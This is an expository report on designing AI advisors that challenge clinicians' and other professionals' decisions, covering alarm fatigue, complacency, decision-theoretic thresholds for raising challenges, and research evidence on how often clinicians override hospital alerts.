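# Designing AI advisors that challenge human decisions without causing complacency or alarm fatigue

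## What an advisor that challenges decisions is, and how it can fail

An AI advisor that challenges decisions is a program that checks a person's decisions and objects when one looks wrong. For example, suppose a doctor enters a prescription for a patient in the first stage of type 2 diabetes. The drug is an alpha-glucosidase inhibitor, which slows the digestion of starch. Before the prescription goes out, the advisor warns that this drug is a second-line treatment and that the guideline recommends metformin first. The doctor may switch to metformin or go ahead anyway, perhaps because this patient fell ill on metformin years ago and nobody entered that in the record.

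The drugs and the wording come from *How to translate therapeutic recommendations in clinical practice guidelines into rules* (Lamy, Ebrahiminia and colleagues, 2010), which describes a program of this kind connected to a French patient record system. Cockpit warnings and air traffic alerts work on the same principle. Older programs could check only what someone had written a rule for. Large language models can read free text, so they can comment on a much wider range of decisions, as AI Consult does in Kenyan clinics.

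A *challenge* is a message that a person's decision may be wrong. It helps only if the person takes it seriously and was still working carefully before it arrived. Frequent pointless challenges make people take them less seriously, and an advisor with a good record of catching mistakes can make people work less carefully.

### Recommending first, or waiting and then objecting

Decision aids differ in whether the person or the system proposes a decision first. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) separates an AI-first workflow, in which the person sees a recommendation and then accepts or rejects it, from a human-first workflow, in which the person must reach a provisional decision before seeing any recommendation. *Critiquing* (Gertner, 1994), a dissertation proposal on software for trauma surgeons, makes a similar distinction based on the program's input. A traditional expert system takes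 a description of the problem and returns a solution, while a critiquing system also takes the user's proposed solution and returns comments on it.

Gertner models the advisor on a senior physician. In the example, a junior surgeon treating a gunshot patient in shock decides on a CT scan of the abdomen before operating. The senior physician interrupts to say that an abdominal X-ray would give the same information sooner, and that a chest X-ray would show whether the bullet had travelled upward. To give useful advice, the senior physician has to understand both the injury and what the junior is trying to achieve.

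An advisor that only recommends an alternative after a person has decided is a poor challenger, because it leaves the person to work out what is wrong with their choice. An earlier version of the French program had this problem. It worked out which drugs the guideline recommended, without regard to the doctor's choice, and raised an alert if the prescription was not among them. It detected mismatches well enough, but it could only say that metformin was the recommended treatment, not what was wrong with the drug the doctor had chosen. Lamy and colleagues rebuilt the program so that a doctor who picks a second-line drug too early gets a different message from one who picks a drug outside the recommendation, although both messages recommend metformin.

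Designers turned to critiquing partly because they worried about how doctors would respond to advice. The first program to be called a critiquing system was ATTENDING, which Perry Miller designed to comment on plans for anaesthesia. According to Gertner, Miller feared that if a program seemed to give the right answer, some doctors would follow it without evaluating it, and others would become frustrated and stop using it. ONCOCIN, a program for cancer treatment, originally recommended treatment plans. Its users disliked having to justify each departure from its recommendations, so its developers changed it to wait for the doctor's plan and then compare that plan step by step with its own.

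An advisor that only objects is one kind of human-first software. Other kinds may show their recommendation in every case, including when they agree with the user. This kind shows nothing when it has no objection, which saves a great deal of attention but leaves the user to interpret the silence. ATTENDING avoided this problem by confirming the decisions it found acceptable. Gertner's design for trauma care, where nobody has time to read confirmations, called for comments only on significant problems and left out trivial differences of preference. An empty screen on such a system can mean that the program checked the decision and found it sound, found a fault too small to mention, or could not check the decision at all, and the user cannot tell which from the screen.

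### The four outcomes

The decision is right or wrong, and the advisor objects or stays silent. That gives four outcomes, each with its own good response.

| | The advisor objects | The advisor stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| **The decision is wrong** | Warranted challenge. Re-examine the decision and change it. | Missed error. Catch it through one's own check. |
| **The decision is right** | Unwarranted challenge. Consider the objection and keep the decision. | Correct silence. Go ahead, on the strength of one's own check. |

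Someone other than the advisor has to define what makes an objection wrong. Lamy and colleagues tested their program against the guidelines and did not look for errors in the guidelines themselves. That is a fair way to test whether software follows a guideline, but for the patient who fell ill on metformin, the same objection would follow the guideline and still be unwarranted. Gertner adds that medicine seldom has one correct way to proceed, so a challenge to a reasonable but unusual plan may also be unwarranted.

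The user knows whether the advisor objected (the table's column) but has to guess whether the decision was wrong (the row). How accurate that guess can be depends on how often decisions are wrong when the advisor objects and when it stays silent. Suppose, as an invented example, that doctors write 1,000 prescriptions, of which 50 are wrong, and the advisor objects to 40 of the wrong ones and 95 of the 950 right ones. Of its 135 challenges, 40 are warranted, or about 30%. This share is called the *positive predictive value*. Of the 865 prescriptions it doesn't challenge, ten are wrong, or a little over 1%.

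So a challenge raises the chance of an error from 5% to 30%, and silence lowers it to about 1%. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) describes how a rational person would use such information. In its example, a factory inspector judges items by length, helped by a light that turns red for a suspected defect and green otherwise. Defective items tend to be longer, but the two groups overlap. The inspector should reject items at a somewhat shorter length than usual after a red light, and only at a somewhat greater length after a green one. Giving some weight to silence is therefore reasonable. But the model also depends on the inspector looking at every item, whatever the light shows, and this is the assumption most likely to fail in practice.

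### Terms for how people respond

The light affects the inspector in two ways, which Joachim Meyer calls *compliance* and *reliance*. In *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001), Meyer suggested that these might be two dimensions of trust in a warning system, and he built a fuller analysis on the distinction in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004). Compliance is acting on a challenge, whether or not it is warranted. Reliance, in Meyer's sense, concerns the periods without a challenge. Douer and Meyer describe a reliant operator as one who turns to other tasks and counts on the system to give notice of any problem.

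Alarm fatigue and complacency are partly independent, and different things influence them. A doctor may dismiss nearly every challenge and still feel reassured when none appears. This is close to the worst outcome, because the advisor corrects few errors and makes the doctor more confident in the ones it misses.

Recent research on AI uses "reliance" more broadly than Meyer does, to mean taking up an AI system's advice at all. In this report, *reliance on silence* refers to Meyer's sense, which is treating the absence of a challenge as a sign that the decision is right. Language models may encourage it. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) notes that people in conversation often infer things from what the other party leaves out. If an advisor discusses a case fluently but doesn't mention the dose, the user may well think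 the dose is fine.

*Appropriate reliance* means following advice when it is right and keeping one's own decision when the advice is wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) emphasizes telling right advice from wrong, since a person who accepts everything from a very accurate system will do well on average without relying on it appropriately. Accepting incorrect advice is over-reliance, and rejecting correct advice is under-reliance. These definitions suit the left-hand column of the table but fit the right-hand column less easily, because a silent advisor has given no advice to accept or reject.

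An *override* is going ahead with the original decision despite a challenge. It is correct if the challenge was unwarranted and a mistake if it was warranted, so a count of overrides alone is little help in judging an advisor. Identifying overrides also takes care, because some doctors cancel an order when the alert appears and then enter it again. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* therefore also counts an identical prescription for the same patient within 48 hours as an override. Other overrides are partial. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a systematic review, includes among its acceptable reasons that the doctor will monitor the patient as recommended. The log records an override because the order stands, but the alert may have prompted the monitoring.

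### Why fatigue and complacency need different cures

*Alert fatigue* is a lasting decline in how well people respond to alerts, caused by too many alerts or irrelevant ones. "Alarm fatigue" is the same decline in response to alarms. PSNet's *Alert Fatigue* (2019), a primer from the patient-safety site of a US government health agency, explains that most alerts in hospital ordering systems have no clinical consequence, so clinicians are right to ignore most of them. They then start to ignore the few that warn of serious harm. The primer describes a teenager in hospital who received 38 times the intended dose of an antibiotic, in large part because colleagues had advised the ordering physician to "just ignore the alerts."

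Fatigue sets in when a doctor no longer reads challenges closely enough to know which ones to dismiss. A high dismissal rate alone does not show fatigue. With the invented advisor above, a doctor who dismissed 70% of challenges would be responding perfectly if those were the 70% that should be dismissed.

*Complacency* is checking less carefully because one expects an automated system to catch errors. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), the standard review, describes it as occurring when a person has several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. On this account, complacency comes from how a busy person divides attention more than from laziness. A closely related problem is *automation bias*, which is relying on a system's advice, or on its silence, instead of examining the evidence oneself. Researchers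 had mostly treated the two separately, and Parasuraman and Manzey combined them in a single model based on attention.

An advisor that waits for the person's decision removes the most obvious route to automation bias, because the person has no recommendation to copy. It does less to prevent complacency, since a doctor who must decide first can still decide hastily, assuming the software will object if anything is badly wrong.

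Alarm fatigue develops when an advisor is often wrong, and it makes people respond poorly to challenges. The natural remedy is to make fewer, better-targeted challenges. Complacency develops when the advisor is usually right. People then work less carefully before any challenge arrives, which does harm mainly in the cases the advisor misses. Preventing this requires something that keeps them examining the evidence, such as a plain statement of what the advisor does not check.

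Reducing alarm fatigue can make complacency more harmful. Suppose the designer sets the invented advisor to object only when the evidence of an error is stronger, so that it challenges 30 of the 50 wrong prescriptions and only 19 of the 950 right ones. Challenges fall from 135 to 49, and the positive predictive value doubles to about 61%, which gives doctors good reason to pay attention. But the advisor also misses 20 errors instead of ten, and only the doctors' own checking can stop those errors from reaching patients.

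One system can cause both failures. In the original version, with its 135 challenges, doctors who stayed as careful as before and acted on every warranted challenge would cut the number of wrong prescriptions from 50 to ten. If fatigue leads them to act on only half of the warranted challenges, 30 remain. If complacency also leads them to write 80 wrong prescriptions per 1,000, the advisor challenges 64 and the doctors correct 32. That leaves 48 wrong prescriptions, almost as many as the 50 they would have sent with no advisor.

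The advisor's own records would look better, but only because there were more errors to find. It would catch 64 errors instead of 40, and its positive predictive value would rise to about 41%.

Over a longer period, people who work with an automated aid can also lose the ability to do the task without it, which is called *deskilling*. Ibrahim and colleagues distinguish over-reliance, a failure of judgment in a particular instance, from dependence, a settled pattern of substituting the system's work for one's own, and argue that either can lead to deskilling. Unlike a complacent doctor, a deskilled one could not check properly even if given a reason to.

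### The order of the design choices

The designer first decides how likely and how harmful an error must be to justify taking someone's attention, then how often and how forcefully to challenge. A passive alert can sit unopened, an interruptive alert requires the person to deal with it before continuing work, and a hard stop blocks the action entirely or until someone else approves it. When several warnings compete, or arrive while the person is busy with something more urgent, the designer must also decide which to rank first, which to delay and which to suppress. Wording matters only after these choices, because people are unlikely to consider an objection they have already learned to click away.

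Those choices all concern the challenge itself. Keeping people's own judgment in use is a separate task that mostly concerns the cases in which the advisor is silent. The evaluator then has to choose measures that distinguish good overrides from bad ones and detect a decline in unaided work. The trial comes last and may begin in *shadow mode*, in which the advisor runs and its challenges are recorded but hidden from everyone. This gives an estimate of how many challenges would be warranted at people's unaided error rate, before anyone can grow tired of the advisor or come to rely on it.

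## Deciding when a challenge is worth making

An advisor can find some chance of error in almost any decision, so the designer needs a rule for when that chance is high enough to justify a challenge. The usual approach in decision theory is to compare the average result of objecting with the average result of staying silent.

### The rule

Suppose an advisor checks a prescription and estimates a probability *p* that it is wrong. If the prescription is wrong and the advisor objects, the doctor corrects it with probability *a* and avoids a harm of size *H*. The expected benefit of objecting is *p* × *a* × *H*.

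Objecting also has two costs. The interruption costs *c*, whether the prescription is right or wrong. And when the prescription is right, which has a probability of 1 − *p*, the doctor may give way and change it anyway. Call the probability of that *b* and the harm it does *D*. A challenge is worth making when

*p* × *a* × *H* > *c* + (1 − *p*) × *b* × *D*

Solving for *p* gives the threshold above which the advisor should object:

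(*c* + *b* × *D*) / (*a* × *H* + *b* × *D*)

Suppose a wrong prescription does harm equivalent to 100 minutes of a doctor's time, whether the doctor wrote it unaided or was talked into it, and an interruption takes 2 minutes. Doctors correct half of the wrong prescriptions that the advisor challenges and abandon a tenth of the right ones. A challenge is then worth making if the probability that the prescription is wrong exceeds (2 + 10) / (50 + 10), or 20%. If doctors never abandoned a right prescription, this threshold would be only 4%, so most of it comes from the risk of talking them out of good prescriptions. If they still abandoned a tenth of the right ones but corrected only a quarter of the wrong ones, the threshold would rise to 34%.

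The rule is a version of one that Horvitz described in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) for an office assistant called LookOut. LookOut read a user's email, estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something, and opened the calendar if that probability was high enough. To set this threshold, Horvitz gave a value to each of four outcomes (acting or not, when the user did or did not want help) and found the probability at which acting and not acting had equal expected value. The threshold is higher for someone deep in another task, who would find an unwanted calendar more annoying, and lower for someone in a hurry, who loses more when wanted help fails to appear.

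### Putting numbers on the rule

A designer can estimate *p* in shadow mode. Reviewers who cannot see the advisor's scores judge which decisions were wrong, and the designer checks whether, for example, about 30% of decisions scored 30% were wrong. Raw scores often fail this check, but the designer can correct them by replacing each score with the error rate found at that score. In *Evidence of Absence* (2026), which describes a system that warns drivers of hidden hazards, this kind of correction cut the average gap between scores and actual frequencies from about 17 percentage points to 3.

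Shadow mode gives no information about *a* and *b*, and a live system's override rate doesn't separate them. Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2024), in *The Value of AI Advice*, propose a practice period on cases where mistakes harm nobody. The expert makes a decision, states their confidence, sees the advice and accepts or rejects it. The designer then fits a model that predicts acceptance from the expert's confidence and the advisor's.

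*H* is the harm that a correction prevents, which may be much less than the harm the error could do. Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel point out in *Attention-Sensitive Alerting* (1999) that the value of an email alert depends on how soon the user would have checked the inbox anyway. Likewise, if a pharmacist would catch a wrong dose an hour later, *H* includes only the harm from that extra hour. The benefit also depends on what the person does next. *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (2026), a study of chess, points out that the theoretically best move may assume follow-up moves that a human player won't find. If the advisor can intervene only once, the best move to recommend is the one that leads to the best position for that player. Similarly, a doctor may gain little from a suggestion to switch to a drug that requires monitoring the clinic can't provide.

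The burden of an interruption is harder to measure, because it includes lost concentration as well as reading time. Horvitz and colleagues estimated it by using the calendar, sounds in the room and the software in use to infer the user's likely activities, then averaging the burden across them. A simpler method is to ask how many challenges people would put up with to prevent one error. Wolczynski and colleagues use a ratio of this sort, and in one of their examples ten contradictions are as bad as one wrong decision.

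When people can't agree on how to weigh false alarms against missed errors, the designer can set a limit on false alarms and catch as many errors as possible within it. The limit should be in units people can picture, such as false alarms per hour, because a small percentage can still mean frequent alarms. The developers of the driving system tried limiting false alarms to 1%, 2% and 5% of the short stretches of recording they tested, which produced 58, 107 and 262 false alarms per hour of hazard-free driving. These estimates are rough because they come from about six minutes of hazard-free recording, but even the lowest is nearly one a minute.

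### Two advisors and 1,000 decisions

Suppose people make 1,000 decisions and 100 are wrong. A sensitive advisor and a stricter one each check all of them. Every figure in this table is assumed or follows from the assumptions.

| | Sensitive advisor | Stricter advisor |
|---|---|---|
| Warranted challenges | 80 | 60 |
| Unwarranted challenges | 90 | 18 |
| Positive predictive value | 47% | 77% |
| Share of warranted challenges that people act on | 50% | 85% |
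| Errors corrected | 40 | 51 |

The sensitive advisor detects more errors, but people correct more errors with the stricter one because they act on a larger share of its warranted challenges. The stricter advisor makes three warranted challenges for every four from the sensitive one, so its response rate must be at least a third higher to produce as many corrections. If people act on 50% of the sensitive advisor's warranted challenges, the stricter one produces more corrections only if they act on more than 67% of its own. If the stricter advisor's rate stays at 85%, the sensitive one produces more corrections once its rate passes 64%. Above 75%, the sensitive advisor produces more corrections even if people act on every warranted challenge from the stricter one.

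These figures leave out the costs. With the costs from the earlier example included, the sensitive advisor's net benefit equals about 28 corrected errors and the stricter one's about 48. The stricter advisor would then need only a 52% response rate to match the sensitive one at 50%.

Extra challenges can reduce the total number of corrections even when, on average, they pass the threshold. If the sensitive advisor makes all the stricter one's challenges, it also makes 92 others, of which 20 (22%) are warranted. That is just above the 20% threshold for a response rate of 50%. These extra challenges lead to ten more corrections, but the response rate for the other 60 warranted challenges falls from 85% to 50%, which loses 21 corrections. The rule doesn't account for this loss because it treats the person's response as fixed, when each challenge can affect the response to all the others. A designer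 should therefore use the rule to rank possible challenges, then choose the cut-off by comparing the total results of different settings.

The cut-off also depends on how common errors are. Suppose the same two advisors work with more careful people, who get only 10 decisions in 1,000 wrong. If each advisor flags the same shares of wrong and right decisions as before, the positive predictive value falls to about 7% for the sensitive one and 23% for the stricter one. A cut-off that suits trainees may therefore be far too low for experienced staff. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey, describes the same problem as a lasting cause of alert fatigue among security analysts, because real attacks are so rare that even a very accurate detector produces mostly false alarms.

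### Why the model's accuracy is not enough

The threshold for raising a challenge should be chosen for how well the model and the human perform together, rather than fixed where the model performs best in testing. In *Systems with Human Monitors*, Sorkin and Woods (1985) studied flight decks, power plants and other places where an automatic monitor alerts a human, who then examines the evidence and decides what to do. They modelled the two as a single detection system, in which each sees a noisy version of the same situation and their errors partly overlap. The usual practice was to set the alarm for the best balance between the machine's own detections and false alarms. In their analysis, this setting did not give the best results for machine and human together, and adjusting it to the operator's workload could bring large gains.

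Some experimental evidence suggests that people respond more strongly to advice when it is scarce. In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, Noti and Chen (2022) asked people to estimate how likely criminal defendants were to break the terms of their release before trial. One group saw an algorithm's estimate in randomly chosen cases, so some participants saw it more often than others by chance. Those who saw it less often tended to follow it more (the correlation between frequency and acceptance was −0.23). When the algorithm's estimate differed from their own, participants in this group as a whole adopted its exact estimate 68% of the time, compared with 31% in a group that saw it in every case. The experiment does not isolate the cause of this difference between the groups, and a session of 50 cases is far shorter than months in a clinic. It supports the direction of the difference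 I assumed between the two advisors, but not its size.

The frequency of an advisor's challenges and their accuracy may also have separate effects. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) distinguishes models in which people respond to how often an algorithm recommends action from models in which they respond to how often it is wrong. In the first kind, even a perfectly accurate advisor could raise more challenges than people have time for.

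The advisor's accuracy is also a misleading guide to whether it should challenge, because a challenge arises only when it disagrees with the person. Suppose the person is right 90% of the time, the advisor is right 80% of the time, there are two possible answers, and their errors are independent. The advisor is right and the person wrong in 8% of cases, and the reverse is true in 18%. So when they disagree, the person is wrong 31% of the time, which is above the 20% threshold in the earlier example. A less accurate advisor can therefore make worthwhile challenges if its mistakes differ from the person's. If they make the same mistakes, the advisor's accuracy is of little use because it won't challenge the person when both are wrong.

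### Advisors that learn when to speak

A designer can train the advisor on records of how people decide, instead of setting one threshold by hand. Noti and Chen trained a program to predict, from the case and the person's first estimate, whether the algorithm's estimate would be closer to the truth than the person's. They tested it on 1,096 online participants, each of whom judged 50 defendants. After participants made a first estimate, one group never saw the algorithm's estimate, one always saw it, one saw it at random, and one saw it when the trained program chose. The researchers used the known outcomes to show a fifth group the algorithm's estimate only when it was more accurate than the participant's.

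On a scale where 1 is perfect, participants scored 0.719 without advice, 0.755 when advice came at random, 0.770 when they always received it, and 0.781 when a trained program decided whether to give it. The program gave advice in 37% of cases, and its decision to advise or stay silent was right 74% of the time. Perfect timing raised the score to 0.825, compared with about 0.80 for the algorithm alone. The program therefore missed most of the gain that better timing could add over constant advice.

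Selective advice also preserved more of people's own judgment. The algorithm never predicted a risk of zero, but unaided participants did in 10.5% of cases, and they were more accurate than usual in those cases. Participants who always saw the algorithm's estimates almost stopped predicting zero, while those with the trained program still did so in 11% of cases.

Participants in the experiment couldn't revise their estimates when no advice came, so relying on silence had little chance to do harm. The 2025 study *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall but Increases False Negatives* gives reason to worry about such reliance. Withholding doubtful AI predictions partly offset the harm that inaccurate ones did to clinicians' decisions, but clinicians who learned that the AI had abstained missed significantly more of the conditions that were present. The rule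 above treats silence as having no effect, which may not be true.

Wolczynski and colleagues train the content of the advice as well as its timing. Their formula has the same structure as the rule above: it adds a fixed penalty for each contradiction to the expected harm of the final decision, given the chance that the expert accepts the advice. Their program, TeamRules, adds and removes if-then rules to reduce this total, and it gives advice only when doing so is expected to work better than giving none.

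Tests of TeamRules used simulated experts and data on heart disease, loans and staff turnover. In one heart disease setting, the expert was right 83% of the time and a conventional model 78%. An advisor that contradicted the expert whenever this model disagreed made the results worse, even when contradictions carried no penalty. TeamRules either improved the results or avoided making them worse. In another test, the simulated doctor was right for 90% of men and 60% of women, but was 97.5% confident in every case. Although most of the patients were men, 65% of TeamRules' advice was about women. The doctor was nearly twice as likely to accept advice about women from TeamRules as from the conventional advisor.

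The simulated experts were less realistic in how they responded to repeated interruptions. Their chance of accepting advice depended on their own confidence and the advisor's, but not on how many times the advisor had already interrupted them. The simulations therefore penalize each interruption but don't model alert fatigue. Also, because a challenge is expected to help less when an expert is unlikely to listen, the most stubborn experts may receive the fewest challenges. That is reasonable for minor errors, but when experts often ignore challenges to serious errors, it is better to change how the advisor objects than to have it object less often.

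The review *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) counted nine works that learn when or how to intervene and six that use rules or thresholds. Learned policies can adapt to the individual, but their behavior is harder to guarantee. Fixed rules are easy to inspect but tend to fail when conditions change.

### Advising or taking over

Sometimes it is best for the AI to make the decision itself. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025; latest version August 2026) compared this option with several kinds of assistance. Participants judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. The AI was GPT-4o without internet access, and the researchers adjusted its scores so that a score of 70% meant a 70% chance that the statement was true.

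In the first stage, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements while seeing the AI's score. They were right 73.5% of the time, almost the same as the AI alone at 73.3%. When the AI's score was 50%, people were right 62% of the time, so their own judgment helped. But when the score was below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better by following it. They also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when it was completely unsure.

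From these results the researchers predicted how other designs would perform, and then tested five of them on new participants.

| Design | Statements judged correctly |
|---|---|
| People work without the AI | 68.9% |
| People always see the AI's score | 72.3% |
| People see one of three levels instead of the exact score | 72.5% |
| The AI decides when confident; people decide the rest unaided | 74.7% |
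| The AI decides when confident; people see its score on the rest | 74.9% |

In the best designs, the AI handled the cases it was confident about and people handled the rest. Showing people the AI's score on those remaining cases made no detectable difference. The predictions were all within two percentage points of the results, which suggests that designers can learn a lot from one well-planned trial without testing every design.

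People under-responded to the AI mainly because they were overconfident in their own information. Correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by an estimated 1.7 points, while correcting their underuse of the AI's information would have added only 0.1. Seeing the AI's score cut effort by 9% to 11% overall but had little effect on the quality of people's own information. According to the paper, earlier research found the opposite among radiologists, who under-responded because they gave too little weight to the AI, not because they were overconfident. A designer can't assume that a remedy for one group will work for the other.

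These participants saw the AI's score before deciding, so the study does not test how people respond to an objection. However, three levels worked as well as the exact score, which suggests that an objection need not carry much detail. A challenge has only two levels, objection and silence. *Calibrated Coarsening* (Dreyfuss and Hoong, 2025) argues that reducing an AI's output to a few levels can improve decisions if the designer places the boundaries with people's biases in mind. *Coarsening Signals in Human-AI Interaction* (Hoong and Dreyfuss, 2024) reports such an improvement among loan underwriters, despite the lost information.

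### Rare and irreversible harms

The rule works best for common errors that do moderate harm. If an error could kill the patient, the designer might value the harm at 100,000 minutes rather than the 100 in the earlier example. With the other figures unchanged, the threshold would fall from 20% to about 1 in 4,000. At that level, thousands of unwarranted challenges could accompany each warranted one, and doctors would not keep acting on half of the warranted ones. It would also be hard to tell whether the risk was above the threshold. If no such error appeared in 10,000 recorded decisions, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, which is above the threshold.

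A simulation by Wolczynski and colleagues used a milder imbalance, penalizing a missed case of heart disease three times as heavily as a false diagnosis and giving contradictions no penalty. TeamRules reversed 71% of the doctor's misses in younger patients. But it contradicted the doctor in 28% of all cases and was right in only 35% of those, and the doctor made 18% more errors than without it. The result still counted as an improvement because the extra errors were the kind with the smaller penalty. A real doctor might have stopped listening to TeamRules well before making that many extra errors.

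The case for silence is therefore stronger than the size of the harm suggests. But a quick check is a tiny burden compared with a death, which favors a challenge. An advisor can address both concerns by challenging only a short list of specific dangers, such as a dose many times the maximum. Blocking the action doesn't depend on how the doctor responds, and it makes sense if the action is almost never right and a delay is safe. If the patient may die without the drug, a wrong block can also do irreversible harm.

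### Facts that only the person knows

The advisor's estimate of *p* is an average over all cases that look the same in its data, so it can't account for reasons missing from the record. For example, a doctor may avoid metformin because it once made the patient ill, which the record doesn't mention. Shadow mode can hide this problem, because reviewers who read the same record will also judge the decision wrong. The designer should ask a sample of doctors for their reasons before counting their decisions as errors.

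If most departures from the guideline turn out to have good reasons, the advisor should stay silent about them. If many don't, it should ask about them. Horvitz included asking the user as a third option between acting and doing nothing. Asking is less useful than acting when the user wants the action, but less annoying when the user doesn't, so it is the best choice when the probability that the user wants the action is in a middle range. An advisor could ask whether there is a reason to avoid metformin, and store the answer so it doesn't have to ask again. Automation is the weakest option here because the program would decide without that information.

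### Questions of value

A patient with advanced cancer may prefer a few good months at home to a longer life with more treatment. There may be no fact that makes this choice wrong, so *p*, the chance of error, has no clear meaning. An advisor trained on past decisions could still report a high *p* because most patients chose differently. This is a strong reason not to challenge the choice itself. But a challenge can be useful if it concerns a factual matter the choice depends on, such as whether the survival estimate is right or whether the treatment plan matches the patient's recorded wishes. Automating the choice would replace the patient's values with those of whoever built the system.

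Values also affect decisions that have a right answer, because the sizes of *H* and *D* depend on them. In Noti and Chen's experiment, participants who used the trained program rated 23% of harmless defendants as high-risk, compared with 38% for participants who always saw the algorithm's estimate. But they also rated more of the defendants who broke their terms as low-risk, 51% compared with 42%. Whether this is an improvement depends on how needless detention is weighed against the harm of a wrong release. More data on the defendants can't settle that, so the designer should get the weights from people with the authority to set them, and publish those weights.

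### An advisor much more accurate than the person

If the advisor is right 99% of the time and the person 90%, with independent errors and two possible answers, the advisor is right in 92% of their disagreements. There is then little reason for it to stay silent when they disagree, except perhaps in training, where people need practice finding their own mistakes. Otherwise, the choice is whether the advisor should challenge the person or take over the decision.

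The argument for letting the advisor decide is that people waste some of its accuracy. Agarwal and colleagues estimated what would happen if their participants worked with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, with web search. Sol alone judged 86.4% of the statements correctly. The estimate fell to 83.0% if people made every decision themselves after seeing Sol's score. The best division of labour still left 14% of the statements to people, but it was less than half a percentage point more accurate than Sol alone. The researchers assumed that people would respond to Sol's scores as they had to GPT-4o's, but people might learn to trust a better model more.

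The argument for keeping a person as the decision-maker is that an advisor that performs well on average can still do badly on some groups of cases, and may get worse when conditions change. A person who still makes decisions has some chance of noticing these problems, unless they have become complacent. Having a second person settle disagreements can help, but it also takes up that person's time.

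Keeping a person in the process can also be a formality. UK data-protection law attaches safeguards to significant decisions made without meaningful human involvement, but *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) warns that organisations may be able to avoid them just by having a human present, even if the AI in effect makes the decision. It recommends active review, with a record of whether the person agreed with the AI and why. If those records show that people accept every challenge without looking at the evidence, the decisions are already automated, and the organisation should apply the safeguards for automated decisions.

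## How often and how forcefully to interrupt: evidence from clinical alerts

Hospital clinicians dismiss most of the alerts they see. Hospitals have the longest record of how people respond to frequent interruptions, but most of the alerts come from simple rules, and many are reminders about routine care rather than challenges to a decision.

### How often clinicians override alerts

Papers on alert fatigue often state that clinicians override 49% to 96% of alerts. The range comes from *Overriding of drug safety alerts in computerized physician order entry* by van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2006), a review of research published up to 2004. They found 17 papers on safety alerts that appear, unrequested, while a doctor enters an order. Only nine gave override rates, seven from teaching hospitals and two from primary care.

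The table of override rates reprinted in the thesis *Drug Safety Alerting in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs, 2009) shows that both ends of the range are rates for particular kinds of alert, not a typical hospital's overall rate. The 49% is the lowest figure from a five-year study in Boston, for alerts about definite drug allergies. The 96% is for drug interactions of medium severity in Boston primary care. In studies that gave one rate for all the alerts they counted, it was between 55% and 94%. The range leaves out warnings of serious overdoses, which doctors at one hospital overrode only 27% of the time.

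Some of the variation in acceptance rates comes from how researchers measure acceptance. Hussain, Reynolds and Zheng (2019), in *Medication safety alert fatigue may be reduced via interaction design*, found three studies that had measured it in two ways. When researchers counted only clicks on the alert's own buttons, doctors accepted 18%, 26% and 40% of alerts. When they also searched the patient's record for later changes, the rates rose to 47%, 41% and 66%, respectively. Counting only clicks misses cases where a doctor closes the alert and then lowers the dose, but searching the record can also count changes the doctor would have made anyway.

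More recent override rates are no lower. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2023) reports that doctors at one hospital overrode 92% of 7,098 alerts. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) examined hospital alerts at the Mayo Clinic in the first half of 2023, excluding those for drug interactions and allergies. Of about 1,500 different interruptive alerts, 11 produced nearly half of all overrides. Staff overrode those 11 about 95% of the time and the others about 75%.

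For *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, Khan and Schnipper (2026) interviewed 22 people who use or manage alerts at a Boston hospital. A member of the information systems team considered an alert "really good" if clinicians accepted it 20% of the time.

Clinicians can override a large share of alerts and still make sound decisions. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013) reviewed 496 overrides of drug-interaction alerts by the 62 clinicians who overrode most often, and judged 68% of the overrides appropriate. The other 32% are worrying because they included drug combinations that can damage the heart or cause a sharp fall in blood pressure.

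### Overload or desensitization

Researchers have two main explanations for why clinicians stop responding to alerts. One is overload, where clinicians receive more alerts than they have time to sort and so miss useful ones. If overload is the cause, a hospital should send fewer useless alerts or simplify the work. The other is desensitization, where clinicians respond to an alert when it is new but gradually get used to it. If desensitization is the cause, the hospital should retire old alerts or change how they look.

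*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) analysed three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians at health centres in and around New York City. The clinicians received about 1.27 million reminders to do things such as give a vaccine or order a test for a diabetic patient, and about 326,000 alerts on drug interactions and allergies. The median clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug alerts.

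Workload, measured by patients and visits per year, made no detectable difference to acceptance. But for each additional reminder that a clinician received per visit, acceptance was 30% lower (95% confidence interval 18% to 40%). This is a relative difference, such as 14% instead of 20%. It compares clinicians with different averages over the year, although people often describe it as comparing the same clinician's visits with many and few reminders.

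Repeats, which were alerts that the same clinician had already received for the same patient that year, made up 26% of the median clinician's reminders and 32% of the drug alerts. A higher share of repeats among reminders was also associated with lower acceptance, by 10% for each rise of five percentage points. Clinicians overrode 88% of a reminder's repeats if they had overridden it the first time, compared with 52% if they had accepted it. For drug alerts, the figures were 99.9% and 58%.

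To look for desensitization, Ancker and colleagues followed six new reminders for at least six months each. Acceptance peaked early and then declined for only one, a flu vaccine reminder, possibly because late in the season more patients have already had the vaccine elsewhere. For two others, acceptance rose slowly for six months and then slowly declined, and the remaining three showed no clear pattern.

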